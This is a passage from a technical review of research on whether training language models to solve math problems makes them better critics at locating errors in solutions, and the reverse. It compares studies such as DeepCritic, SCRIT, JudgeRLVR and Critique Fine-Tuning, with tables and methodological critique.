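A critic can clear this bar while missing most errors. Experts judged 1,080 of the proof writers' 1,860 steps (58%) correct. GPT-4.1, one of the other critics in the study, accepted 98.2% of the correct steps but caught only 14.1% of the wrong ones. It therefore agreed with the experts on about 63% of steps, which is higher than the proof writers' 58%.

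The rule for carried errors widens the gap. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and every later step depends on it, the experts mark seven steps wrong and the solve rate is 30%. The critic's instructions include the same rule, so a critic that detects the mistake at step 4 can reject the other six steps without checking them and score 100%.

Scoring whole proofs would be fairer, but the base rate is a problem there too. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 entirely correct proofs out of 72, so a critic that rejected all of them would be right 94% of the time. To test whether checking is easier than solving, one would need to set a level of reliability that matters in practice, such as catching 90% of errors with few false alarms, and see which models reach it on problems they can't solve.

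The same study offers better evidence that solving ability matters. The researchers tested 29 critics, and the language models among them ranked roughly in order of their ability in difficult mathematics. The weaker critics accepted nearly everything, including wrong steps. GPT-5 caught 78.7% of the wrong steps and Llama 3.3 70B caught 10.1%, while both accepted more than 94% of the correct ones. The researchers suggest that critics may need a minimum level of solving ability, below which errors in a proof look like ordinary steps.

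Model size is a poor guide to how well a model finds errors. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had F1 scores of 53.5, 52.9 and 51.8 for judging steps. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older and much larger model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 26.4.

How long a critic reasons also affects its score. When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, its F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6. With gpt-oss-20b, taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements hardly helped, whereas a single judgement at high effort did much better. The researchers think this is because a critic has to follow a proof step by step, and combining many quick readings can't replace that.

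## What happens when one skill is trained and the other tested

One way to test whether learning to solve problems makes a model a better critic is to train it only to solve problems and measure its error detection before and after. This is more direct than comparing finished models, which can't settle the question. The reverse experiment is to train a model only to judge solutions and measure how well it solves problems.

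### Training to solve, testing verdicts

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* runs both experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each model was trained only to solve, through 1,000 steps of RLVR on competition mathematics, with a reward whenever its final answer matched the key. Another copy was trained only to judge. It also wrote solutions, but it earned a reward only when its verdict on a solution agreed with a program that checked the final answer. The researchers dropped problems that the model always got wrong and gave it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge.

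All the copies then judged solutions written by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Untrained | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve changed the three models' verdict accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, an average of almost zero. The researchers conclude that better solving does not bring better verification. The largest model's results don't fit that conclusion well, because training to solve improved its verdicts nearly as much as training to judge did. Transfer may require a model of a certain size, but with only one model at each size, this pattern could easily be chance.

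The smallest model scored 45.6%, which is below the 50% a coin toss would average whatever the mix of right and wrong solutions. A model can score below 50% if it favours the verdict that is less often correct or fails to give a readable one. Judging practice probably corrects both faults, which solving practice does not, so some of the 16.7-point gain from judging may have little to do with understanding mathematics.

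In this experiment, the critic judges whether a solution is correct but never names a wrong step, so the results don't measure how well it locates the first error. Its verdict is scored only against whether the solution's final answer is correct, as in Lu and colleagues' comparison of 37 models.

It is also unclear how much solving skill there was to transfer. The main table of solving scores leaves out the untrained models. For the smallest model, the researchers report accuracy on four benchmarks, taking the most common of 32 answers as the model's final answer. The untrained model averaged 23.1%, and the copy trained on solving averaged 23.4%. Voting understates some progress, since a model that becomes more consistent gains more on single attempts than on a vote, but the improvement was evidently small.

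The earlier solve-and-compare model, in which a critic solves the problem with probability p and otherwise matches a given wrong answer with probability q, gives a rough idea of what to expect. The critic's accuracy on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions is

½p + ½[1 − q(1 − p)].

With q = 0.2, ten extra points of solving accuracy add six points of verdict accuracy. One or two extra points of solving accuracy would add about one point of verdict accuracy, which is too little to detect in this experiment. The smallest model's flat result is therefore expected even if everything it learned about solving carried over to judging. The 3-billion-parameter model's fall needs another explanation, such as noise or a new bias towards one verdict.

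In two smaller tests, practice at solving also did little to improve checking. For one, the researchers collected 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite another model's partial solutions to contain mistakes. Each model then had to continue from the faulty beginning. The copies trained on solving recovered only slightly more often than the untrained models, while the copies trained on judging recovered much more often.

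In the other test, the smallest model's verdicts on its own 32 answers influenced the vote. On MATH 500, this lowered the accuracy of the copy trained to solve problems from 54.2% to 53.0% and raised that of the copy trained to judge answers from 55.2% to 56.4%, a change of six problems in each case.

### Models that judge their own answers

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) extends the question to other subjects. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had no instruction training on 14 million examples. They then used RLVR to train separate copies on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, and tool use in a simulated workplace, and one more copy on a mixture of all five. They also combined the five single-subject models by merging their parameters and, separately, by distilling them into one student model.

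Each model then judged its own answers under two conditions. In one, it saw the question and the final answer. In the other, it saw the question and the reasoning but not the final answer, and had to decide whether the reasoning was enough to support a correct one. Both judgements were overall verdicts scored against the answer key, so neither required the model to locate an error.

The table shows averages over four benchmarks, one each in mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. The solving column averages the published scores for the same four benchmarks.

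| Model | Solving | Judging from the answer | Judging from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 58.5 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 69.1 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Programming | 63.0 | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 63.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 67.3 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Tool use | 62.0 | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Mixture of all five | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Merged parameters | 73.0 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
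| Merged by distillation | 73.2 | 78.9 | 81.0 |

The researchers report a correlation of 0.63 between solving problems and judging solutions from the answer, and −0.53 between solving problems and judging solutions from the reasoning. They take this to mean that as solving ability improves, the intuitive sense of whether an answer is right improves too, while careful checking of the reasoning can get worse.

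Both correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The models judged their own answers, so if the scores are plain accuracy, a critic that accepts every answer gets the model's solving score, which alone would produce a positive correlation. Before RLVR, judging from the answer beat this trivial critic by 13.3 points, compared with about 7.5 points for the merged-parameter model and 1.0 for the mixture. The margin fell as solving improved, perhaps partly because a strong solver's remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

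The negative correlation depends on two of the nine models. The table's figures give a correlation of about −0.51, close to the published one, but without the mixture and the tool-use model it shrinks to about −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven models.

Almost half of the mixture's drop from 83.3 to 58.1 comes from instruction following, where its score fell from 72.3 to 27.5. A typical instruction in that benchmark sets a length or a format, and a critic that sees only the reasoning can't check whether the response meets it. The mixture followed the instructions on 93.5% of the prompts, so to score 27.5 it must have rejected about two thirds or more of its own good responses. The prompt told the critic to choose "insufficient" when in doubt, and the scoring program recorded "insufficient" whenever it found no verdict. The scores therefore can't distinguish a lost ability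 to judge from more caution or careless formatting.

Training only on mathematics didn't damage the model's judgement of mathematics. On AIME 2024, its solving score rose from 56.0% to 77.7%, and its score for judging from the reasoning rose from 91.8% to 93.8%. The model trained on the mixture scored 81.2% for solving and 86.2% for judging. The mathematics-only model's score for judging science, however, fell from 73.4% to 56.2%.

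Tool-use training produced the largest improvement in judging. The resulting model scored 95.3% at judging from the reasoning on AIME 2024, though it solved only 57.6% of the problems, barely more than before RLVR. The researchers suggest that tool use forces a model to check what each call returned before deciding on the next one, and that this habit carries over to judging, but they did not test this explanation. If the result holds, judging can improve a good deal with almost no improvement in solving mathematics.

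### Distilled reasoning models as critics

Evidence from distilled models suggests the opposite. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests models on ProcessBench, which requires them to identify the exact first wrong step. The researchers did no training and instead prompted existing models to act as critics, including an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model, both with 32 billion parameters.

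The critic judged solutions in two ways. In the single-pass version, it read the whole solution and named the first wrong step. In the stepwise version, it judged each step in a separate request, with the earlier steps as context. The table gives average F1.

| Critic | Single pass | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.8 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 54.5 | 64.8 |
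| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32B | 75.5 | 78.6 |
| QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model | 74.5 | 79.3 |

In a single pass, the distilled model led its ordinary counterpart by 30.5 points. It also beat the ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 61.2. The lead was 20 points on GSM8K solutions and 35 or more on the two hardest sources, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model beat the ordinary 32-billion-parameter one. However, the comparison includes no ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so it can't show whether distillation helps small critics as much as large ones.

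Some of the distilled model's lead comes from checking more thoroughly. When both 32-billion-parameter models judged each step separately, the ordinary one gained 15.0 points and the distilled one gained 3.1, which shrank the gap to 18.6. About two fifths of the original gap therefore disappeared without any training. The checking method also made a large difference for an early version of QwQ, which scored 50.9 in a single pass, 71.5 by majority vote over eight passes, and 75.3 when it judged each step separately.

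The distilled models were also good at choosing between solutions. The researchers took eight solutions to each problem from three other models, had a critic score them, and counted the highest-scoring one as the answer. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 38.2% without a critic. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model raised it to 48.7%, and the 32-billion-parameter one to 51.1%. The ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 45.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained specifically as a critic reached 43.8%. The researchers think strong problem solving may matter more here than training as a critic, though the critics they compared started from different models.

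Nobody tested the same model before and after distillation, and the ordinary Qwen2.5 went through its own instruction training, so these models differ in more than one respect. R1 also often checks its own steps as it writes, so a student that imitates its traces practises error detection as well as solving. The distilled model may owe its lead to the practice in error detection rather than to any improvement in its answers.

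### Reinforcement learning after distillation

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two, because its starting model, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, had already learned from such traces. Xu, Lan and colleagues taught the model to follow every reasoning step with a short critique and a score of 1 or 0. They first used SFT on 5,056 examples, with critiques by GPT-5, to teach the format. RLVR then rewarded the model for a right final answer, for a last critique that judged that answer correctly and, by a small amount, for correct formatting.

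They also trained a version without the critique reward. It still wrote critiques, and the reward for right answers applied to every token, including those in the critiques. The table shows, in per cent, how well each version judged its own work.

| Version | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 11.4 | 98.8 | 31.1 | 94.3 |
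| RLVR, no critique reward | 21.2 | 95.7 | 31.6 | 93.9 |
| RLVR with critique reward | 42.6 | 89.8 | 57.3 | 85.1 |

Without the critique reward, the model rejected more of its wrong answers, and its F1 for verdicts rose from 20.0 to 34.3. Its F1 for judging individual steps barely changed, from 45.9 to 46.4. Adding the critique reward raised the F1 for verdicts to 56.1 and for steps to 67.4, even though that reward depended only on the verdict about the final answer.

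The full version improved at solving over the same training, from 39.1% after SFT to 48.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. The main table of solving scores omits the version without the critique reward, so we can't tell how much of that version's solving skill failed to transfer to error detection.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Xu and colleagues state. It covers one small model and one random seed. GPT-5-mini, rather than a human, labelled the steps in 240 solutions from each benchmark, and it agreed with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 88% of a sample. The researchers also tried ProcessBench, but the model was too small to report a step number reliably in the required format. Each version of the model also judged its own solutions. The table separates right items from wrong ones, so a change in their proportions can't distort it directly, but the wrong answers that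 remain after training may be harder to spot.

Still, the result agrees with the first experiment. Small models gained little or no ability to tell good steps from bad ones through RLVR on final answers, but they improved considerably when explicitly rewarded for judging.

### Why distillation and RLVR may transfer differently

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training directly, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without instruction training and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by SFT on long traces from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, after discarding traces with wrong answers. They trained another copy by RLVR, using only the answers.

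The two copies did about equally well in mathematics, where the average score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and 53.8% with RLVR. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the average fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with SFT but rose to 53.2% with RLVR.

None of these tests gives the model a solution to criticise. The closest is HaluEval, in which the model has to tell factual text from text with invented content. The starting model scored 35.7%, the RLVR copy 40.7% and the SFT copy 2.3%. Guessing would score far higher than 2.3% on what is close to a yes-or-no question, so poor judgement alone can't explain that result. The SFT copy probably wrote long traces where the scoring program expected a short answer.

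To find the reason, Huan and colleagues compared the probabilities that each copy assigned to the next token with those of the starting model, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.372 on mathematics and 0.283 on instruction following for an SFT copy trained on short traces, and 0.084 and 0.019 for the RLVR copy. On one request to write a resignation email, RLVR changed the ranking of 14 tokens, and SFT on long traces changed 158. Many of the tokens in the SFT group were words like "Wait", "check" and "Alternatively", which don't belong in such an email.

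RLVR changes the model so little because it only reweights the model's own attempts, while SFT pulls every token towards the teacher's text, including the way the teacher reasons. This explains why RLVR does less damage to other skills, but RLVR doesn't necessarily improve them. If a model rarely questions a step, RLVR on final answers may leave that habit largely unchanged. SFT on long traces teaches the model to question steps, which is unhelpful when it writes an email but may be what a critic needs. That would explain why distilled critics do well on ProcessBench while results after RLVR are flat, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

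Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models with a transfer index, which divides a model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics and multiplies by 100. An index of −37 means that the model lost 0.37% elsewhere for every 1% it gained in mathematics. In two families trained by SFT, the larger model lost less on tests that need little reasoning, relative to its gain in mathematics. The index was −166 at 7 billion parameters and −37 at 32 billion in one family, and −35 and −25 in the other. Most RLVR models had positive indices, though one with 32 billion parameters scored −7.

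None of these studies trains students of several sizes on the same diverse synthetic data and then scores them on ProcessBench or another test of first-error location. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* comes closest. It trains models of three sizes identically, but it tests verdicts rather than error location, uses RLVR on existing problems, and does not vary the diversity of the data. The comparison on ProcessBench tests location and includes distilled models of two sizes, but only the larger one has a non-distilled counterpart.

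### Training to judge, testing solving

Skill seems to transfer better from judging to solving than from solving to judging. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the copies trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained only to solve. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks, along with the average response length in tokens.

| Model | Trained to solve | Tokens | Trained to judge | Tokens |
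|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Matching the solvers is impressive only if the solvers had learned something, and this table has no untrained models for comparison. For the smallest model, the voting scores suggest that solving practice added about 0.3 points and judging practice about 2. Averaging also obscures large differences between benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 74.7% on MATH 500 to the solver's 70.9%, but only 11.7% on AIME 2025 to the solver's 18.1%.

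The asymmetry may arise because a judging exercise includes a problem to solve, but a solving exercise includes no solution to judge. A critic that works out the answer and compares it with the given one earns more rewards as it gets better at solving, by the same arithmetic as before, so training it to judge also trains it to solve. The researchers favour a different explanation, that a better judge notices its own mistakes sooner and wastes fewer tokens on pointless checks. The shorter responses are consistent with this, but RLVR for solving often lengthens responses, so the models trained to judge may only have kept their original length.

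Training both skills worked slightly better than training either alone. With alternating phases of solving and judging, the three models averaged 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than with solving practice alone.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, got larger gains with SFT. Their method gives the student both a problem x and a possibly faulty solution y, and raises the probability of a critique c and not of the solution, so the quantity to maximise is

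log P(c | x, y).

The researchers took 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites, with solutions that other models had extracted and cleaned up. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 56% of the solutions correct. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 50,000 of the original solutions, on 50,000 that GPT-4o had approved, and on GPT-4o's own answers. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

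| Starting model (7B) | No fine-tuning | Original solutions | Approved solutions | GPT-4o's solutions | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat the best alternative for every model, by 3.5 to 10.4 points. It kept its lead when the critiques were changed. Qwen2.5-Math reached 52.0% with critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini and 55.1% with critiques of its own solutions. It reached 55.2% with shorter critiques, so extra length can't account for the whole effect.

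However, GPT-4o's critiques suggest improvements as well as identify flaws, so they can contain a good deal of correct working by a stronger model. A student that reads a faulty attempt followed by its repair sees more than a student that reads a solution. The main comparison doesn't isolate the value of judging, because it has no group trained on the same faulty attempts followed by corrected solutions without any verdict or criticism. Wang and colleagues also picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on 500 MATH problems, which inflates the scores of all the trained models. Their main results measure solving, so they don't show that the students became better critics.

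*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest model in these experiments, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. The researchers trained it by SFT on public reasoning traces, then by RLVR on 113,000 mathematics problems. For the judging exercises, they used solutions written by two models, 16 per problem, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. One version trained on solving for 250 steps. Another trained on judging for 145 steps and then on solving for 105. The table compares these with two variants, one that trained only on judging and one that began with judging and solving mixed. The last column covers five tests in science, programming, general knowledge, logic and instruction following.

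| Training after SFT | Mathematics | Tokens | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 22,600 | 74.5% |
| Solving | 76.1% | 23,400 | 73.7% |
| Judging | 75.9% | 22,400 | 77.8% |
| Mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 16,400 | 75.0% |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 14,800 | 78.1% |

Training on judging alone raised mathematics scores by 1.9 points, about as much as training on solving alone, which raised them by 2.1. The benefit of judging practice appeared when solving practice followed it, and the resulting model's responses were also 37% shorter than those of the model trained only on solving. Judging alone did not shorten responses, unlike in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. This supports the suspicion that training those smaller models to judge had only kept their responses from getting longer.

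The order of training hardly mattered in mathematics, where starting with a mixture did as well as starting with judging. It mattered more in other subjects, where judging first gave 78.1% and the mixture 75.0%. Training on judging alone reached 77.8% in those subjects, which accounts for nearly all of that advantage.

In mathematics, half of the 3.7-point lead over training on solving alone comes from one contest, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, where the score rose from 60.8% to 70.0%. Duo and colleagues report one run of each version, so it's unclear how much of the lead would remain if the experiment were repeated. They argue that the model learned to recognise bad lines of reasoning and then avoided them. But they don't report how accurate its verdicts were before or after the judging stage, or whether that accuracy lasted once it went back to solving. The final model may be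 a good critic, or it may have gained from 145 steps of working through problems in a new format.

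## Synthetic data that teaches error detection

*JudgeRLVR* and *Critique Fine-Tuning* used judging exercises mainly to produce better solvers, but other researchers build similar data to produce better critics. Each training item needs a problem, a solution, and a label identifying the earliest wrong step or indicating that there is none. SFT also needs a written critique that explains the label. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because a program only has to compare the critic's answer with the label.

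Labeling errors by hand takes a lot of work, as it did for ProcessBench, so much of the research on training critics is about getting reliable labels without human annotators.

### Obtaining wrong steps and their labels

The simplest way to get flawed solutions is to collect those that models already produce. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer competition problems and kept the solutions with correct final answers. They then used a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, to find the earliest wrong step in each. The models made these errors naturally, but the labels depend on Qwen3-32B's judgment and may be wrong.

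A developer can instead insert an error into a correct solution, so that its location is known. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of logical deductions that a program has verified. They corrupt one step with an error suited to the rule it uses, and the program recomputes every later step from the corrupted result. In one chain, the rule is that exactly one of two statements is true. The first is false, so the second must be true, but the corrupted step misapplies the rule as "both or neither" and concludes that the second is false too. For errors like this, the program also confirms that the earlier steps don't imply the new conclusion. A final stage turns the chain into ordinary sentences.

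Some of these errors leave the conclusion unchanged. In a story about a baker called Monkey Buns, the flawed chain skips the step that establishes what his pastries look like, then applies a rule that depends on it. The chain still correctly concludes that he never took over the family bakery. A check of the final answer would pass it, as it passes the tan 315° solution.

The third method estimates how much each step helps or harms the solution. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, cut a solution off after each step and had the model complete it 16 times from there. The estimated value of step i is

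Qᵢ = (number of completions that reach the right answer) / 16.

If 12 of 16 completions succeed before a step and only 3 of 16 succeed after it, the value Q falls from 0.75 to 0.19, and the step probably contains an error. One labelling rule marks a step as wrong only if every completion after it fails, so it would not mark this one. Another marks a step as wrong if the ratio Qᵢ / Qᵢ₋₁ is at or below a threshold, such as 0.8. The ratio here is 0.25, so this rule would mark the step as wrong.

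Completions show whether a step hurts the final answer, not whether the step is valid. In the tangent solution, a model will get −1 whether it ignores the false claim about signs or continues from it and divides √2/2 by −√2/2. Nearly all the completions succeed, so either rule would probably label the wrong step as right. A valid step can also be labeled wrong if it starts an approach that the model is too weak to finish.

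### DeepCritic: written critiques, then reinforcement learning

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a critic in two stages. For the first, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote critiques of solutions from PRM800K, in which people had already labelled the steps. The procedure has four parts:

1. The larger model reads the whole solution but critiques one step at a time, stopping at the first wrong one. When it critiqued a whole solution in one pass, it wrote very little about each step.
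2. It then critiques its own critique, either by checking the step in a different way or by looking for a flaw in what it wrote. The researchers sampled 16 of these second critiques for each step and chose one at random from those that agreed with the human label.
3. They kept a solution only if the second critiques agreed with the human labels on every step.
4. The model merged the two critiques of each step into one text, with pauses and second thoughts, as if it had written them in one go.

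This produced about 4,500 critiques. The second look corrected mistakes in the first. In the final set, the first critique had accepted 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps (14%) and rejected 738 of the 23,706 right ones (3%). Each critique stops at the first error, so a flawed solution contributes exactly one wrong step, and about nine in ten of the solutions must be flawed.

In the second stage, Yang and colleagues trained the critic with reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct final judgement and 0 otherwise. They ran this stage separately on 40,700 solutions with human labels from PRM800K and on 14,200 solutions by small Qwen models, with labels based on completions. For the Qwen solutions, a step counted as the first error only if every completion from that step and from each later step failed, while more than half of the completions from each earlier step succeeded. They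 discarded wrong solutions that had no such step.

The table gives each critic's average F1 over six test sets: the four parts of ProcessBench, the PRM800K test set, and a set of GSM8K problems called MR-GSM8K.

| Critic | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 54.6 |
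| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8B | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 63.4 |
| DeepCritic 7B, after SFT | 54.1 |
| DeepCritic 7B, then reinforcement learning on automatic labels | 63.5 |
| DeepCritic 7B, then reinforcement learning on human labels | 67.1 |

Training on the 4,500 critiques raised the 7-billion-parameter model by 20 points, almost to the level of the 72-billion-parameter model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning then added 9.4 points with automatic labels and 13.0 with human labels. The human-labelled set was nearly three times as large, so the 3.6-point difference can't be attributed to label quality alone.

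Among ordinary models, larger critics far outperformed smaller ones from the same family. But the two distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, beat every ordinary model in the table, including those with 70 billion or more. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability acquired elsewhere transfers to criticism. Their table also includes an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which the earlier comparison of distilled critics lacked. On ProcessBench alone, the distilled model of that size averages 61.3 and the ordinary one 32.7, a gap close to the 30.5-point lead at 32 billion parameters in the earlier comparison. Prompts also matter. The same distilled model scored only 54.5 on ProcessBench in the earlier test, when it judged each solution in one pass.

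The Qwen2.5-Math models were trained specifically for mathematics, yet at both sizes they were worse critics than the general Qwen2.5 models. Srivatsa and colleagues saw the same weakness in Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the best solver in their study. The distilled models' advantage may therefore come less from solving skill than from R1's tendency to check its own steps.

The distilled Qwen also scored about the same as the version of DeepCritic that used automatic labels in its second stage. A small model trained to copy a strong reasoner's solutions was therefore about as good a critic as one trained with a pipeline designed to teach criticism.

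A critic can flag a step as wrong for a bad reason. One example in *DeepCritic* asks for the least perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer x, writes 4x + 12 = y², and correctly claims that y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues present this step as wrong, and their critic rejects it on the grounds that y only has to be even. This overlooks that x is even, which makes (y − 2)(y + 2) = 4x + 8 a multiple of 8. Two even numbers that differ by 4 can have such a product only if both are multiples of 4. In the smallest solution, y = 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. Reinforcement learning would still give this critique full reward if the label marked the same step, because the reward ignores the explanation.

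The critiques were still useful. When Qwen2.5-72B revised its answers to 500 MATH problems using DeepCritic's feedback, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. With feedback from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, it fell to 76.2%. Feedback from the distilled Qwen raised it to 83.4%. However, that model often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error and wrote out the right answer, so some of its apparent skill as a critic was skill at solving the problems.

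### Critiques written beside a correct solution

DeepCritic needs a larger model to write the critiques and people to label the steps. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with critiques it wrote itself. The method, SCRIT, starts with solutions by seven models to 452,000 problems and keeps only the problems with at least one right and one wrong answer.

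The critic receives a correct solution along with the one it has to judge. It lists the key ideas in the correct solution, checks the other solution step by step, stops at the first error, and writes a correction. It then checks its correction without the reference, and the researchers keep the critique only if this check finds no error in the correction. This removes critiques that approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference. The training examples leave out the reference solution, so the model has to learn to judge without it.

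About half of the 665,000 critiques passed this filter, including 92% of those for GSM8K problems but only 27% of those for Olympiad problems. The filter therefore skews the data towards easy problems, where the model's judgement is most reliable.

Training on 170,000 of these critiques, half of them about wrong solutions, raised the model's average score across PRM800K and the four parts of ProcessBench from 37.8 to 45.0. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 58.9. These figures aren't comparable with DeepCritic's, because Tang and colleagues also required an accurate correction. Under their scoring, the untrained model averages 41.3 on ProcessBench alone, compared with 52.4 in the DeepCritic tests.

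The reference solution accounts for much of the gain. When the model wrote critiques of the same solutions without a reference, its score levelled off at about 38.7 because it tended to approve flawed solutions. Tang and colleagues also had the model insert errors into correct solutions and then critique them. Training on these critiques lowered its accuracy at correcting solutions from 53.0% to 49.0%, while SCRIT raised it to 58.3%. The inserted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables.

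Further tests used 10,000 examples, and the standard version scored 40.2. Restricting the problems to GSM8K and MATH lowered the score to 38.8, so problem diversity helped slightly. Using solutions from only one of the seven models gave scores between 39.2 and 40.9, so it hardly mattered which model had made the mistakes. Removing the filter on corrections lowered the score by 3.0 points, more than either of the other changes.

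Model size mattered much more. After SCRIT training, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 12.5, 29.9 and 45.1. Tang and colleagues report no scores before training for the two smallest, so we can't tell which size gained most. The score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 35.8 to 41.5, a slightly smaller gain than the largest model's.

### Labels from completions alone

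Xiong and colleagues trained their critic without human labels or critiques from a larger model. They labelled steps in solutions to about 40,000 problems using completions, which took about 14 days on eight high-end GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model. They then had the critic reason about each step in writing before judging it right or wrong, and rewarded it when its judgment matched the label.

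The 7-billion-parameter critic reached an F1 of 61.9 on ProcessBench. The best PRM that the researchers trained by SFT on the same labels, which judged without reasoning, scored 39.7. RL-TANGO, another 7-billion-parameter critic, was rewarded in training only for its verdict on the final answer and scored 43.9. The gap between the two critics suggests that labels for individual steps help, although the critics also differ in other ways.

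The critic's score also depended on the labelling rule. It was 53.8 when a step counted as wrong only if every completion failed, and 60.5 to 61.9 under rules based on how a step changed the chance of success. Rules of the second kind can catch an error even if the model sometimes recovers from it.

The benefits were much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.2 at best. In one comparison, writing out reasoning before judging raised the larger critic's score by 12.6 points and the smaller one's by only 1.9. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can draw on more reasoning ability when it judges.

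Even a mild imbalance in the training labels lowered the larger critic's score, which fell from 60.5 to 47.9 when 56.5% of the steps were labeled "right" instead of half. The critic had learned to accept most steps, which earns a decent reward when most labels are positive.

### A student that beats its teacher

Ding and colleagues wanted a critic that could detect wrong steps in solutions with correct answers, which RLVR rewards as much as flawless ones. Qwen3-32B, used as a judge, classified 20% to 40% of the correct-answer solutions from three models as having wrong steps. When the researchers trained one of those models with RLVR, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct-answer solutions with wrong steps stayed at about 30%.

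Their critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It earns 1 for correctly saying whether a solution is flawed and −1 for getting this wrong. When it correctly calls a solution flawed, it also loses

|predicted step − labelled step| / number of steps.

If the label names step 3 of a ten-step solution and the critic names step 5, the critic's reward is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A near miss therefore reduces the reward only slightly, which also limits the harm from labels that are off by a step.

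The trained critic scored 89.4 on ProcessBench solutions with right answers, up from 81.2 before training and above the 87.8 of Qwen3-32B, the teacher that supplied the labels. On the whole of ProcessBench, it scored 83.3, up from 77.1 and above the teacher's 82.0. The critic may have outscored its teacher because Ding and colleagues filtered the training data. Qwen3-32B labelled each solution three times, and they kept only solutions whose three labels agreed, so the critic learned from the teacher's most consistent judgements.

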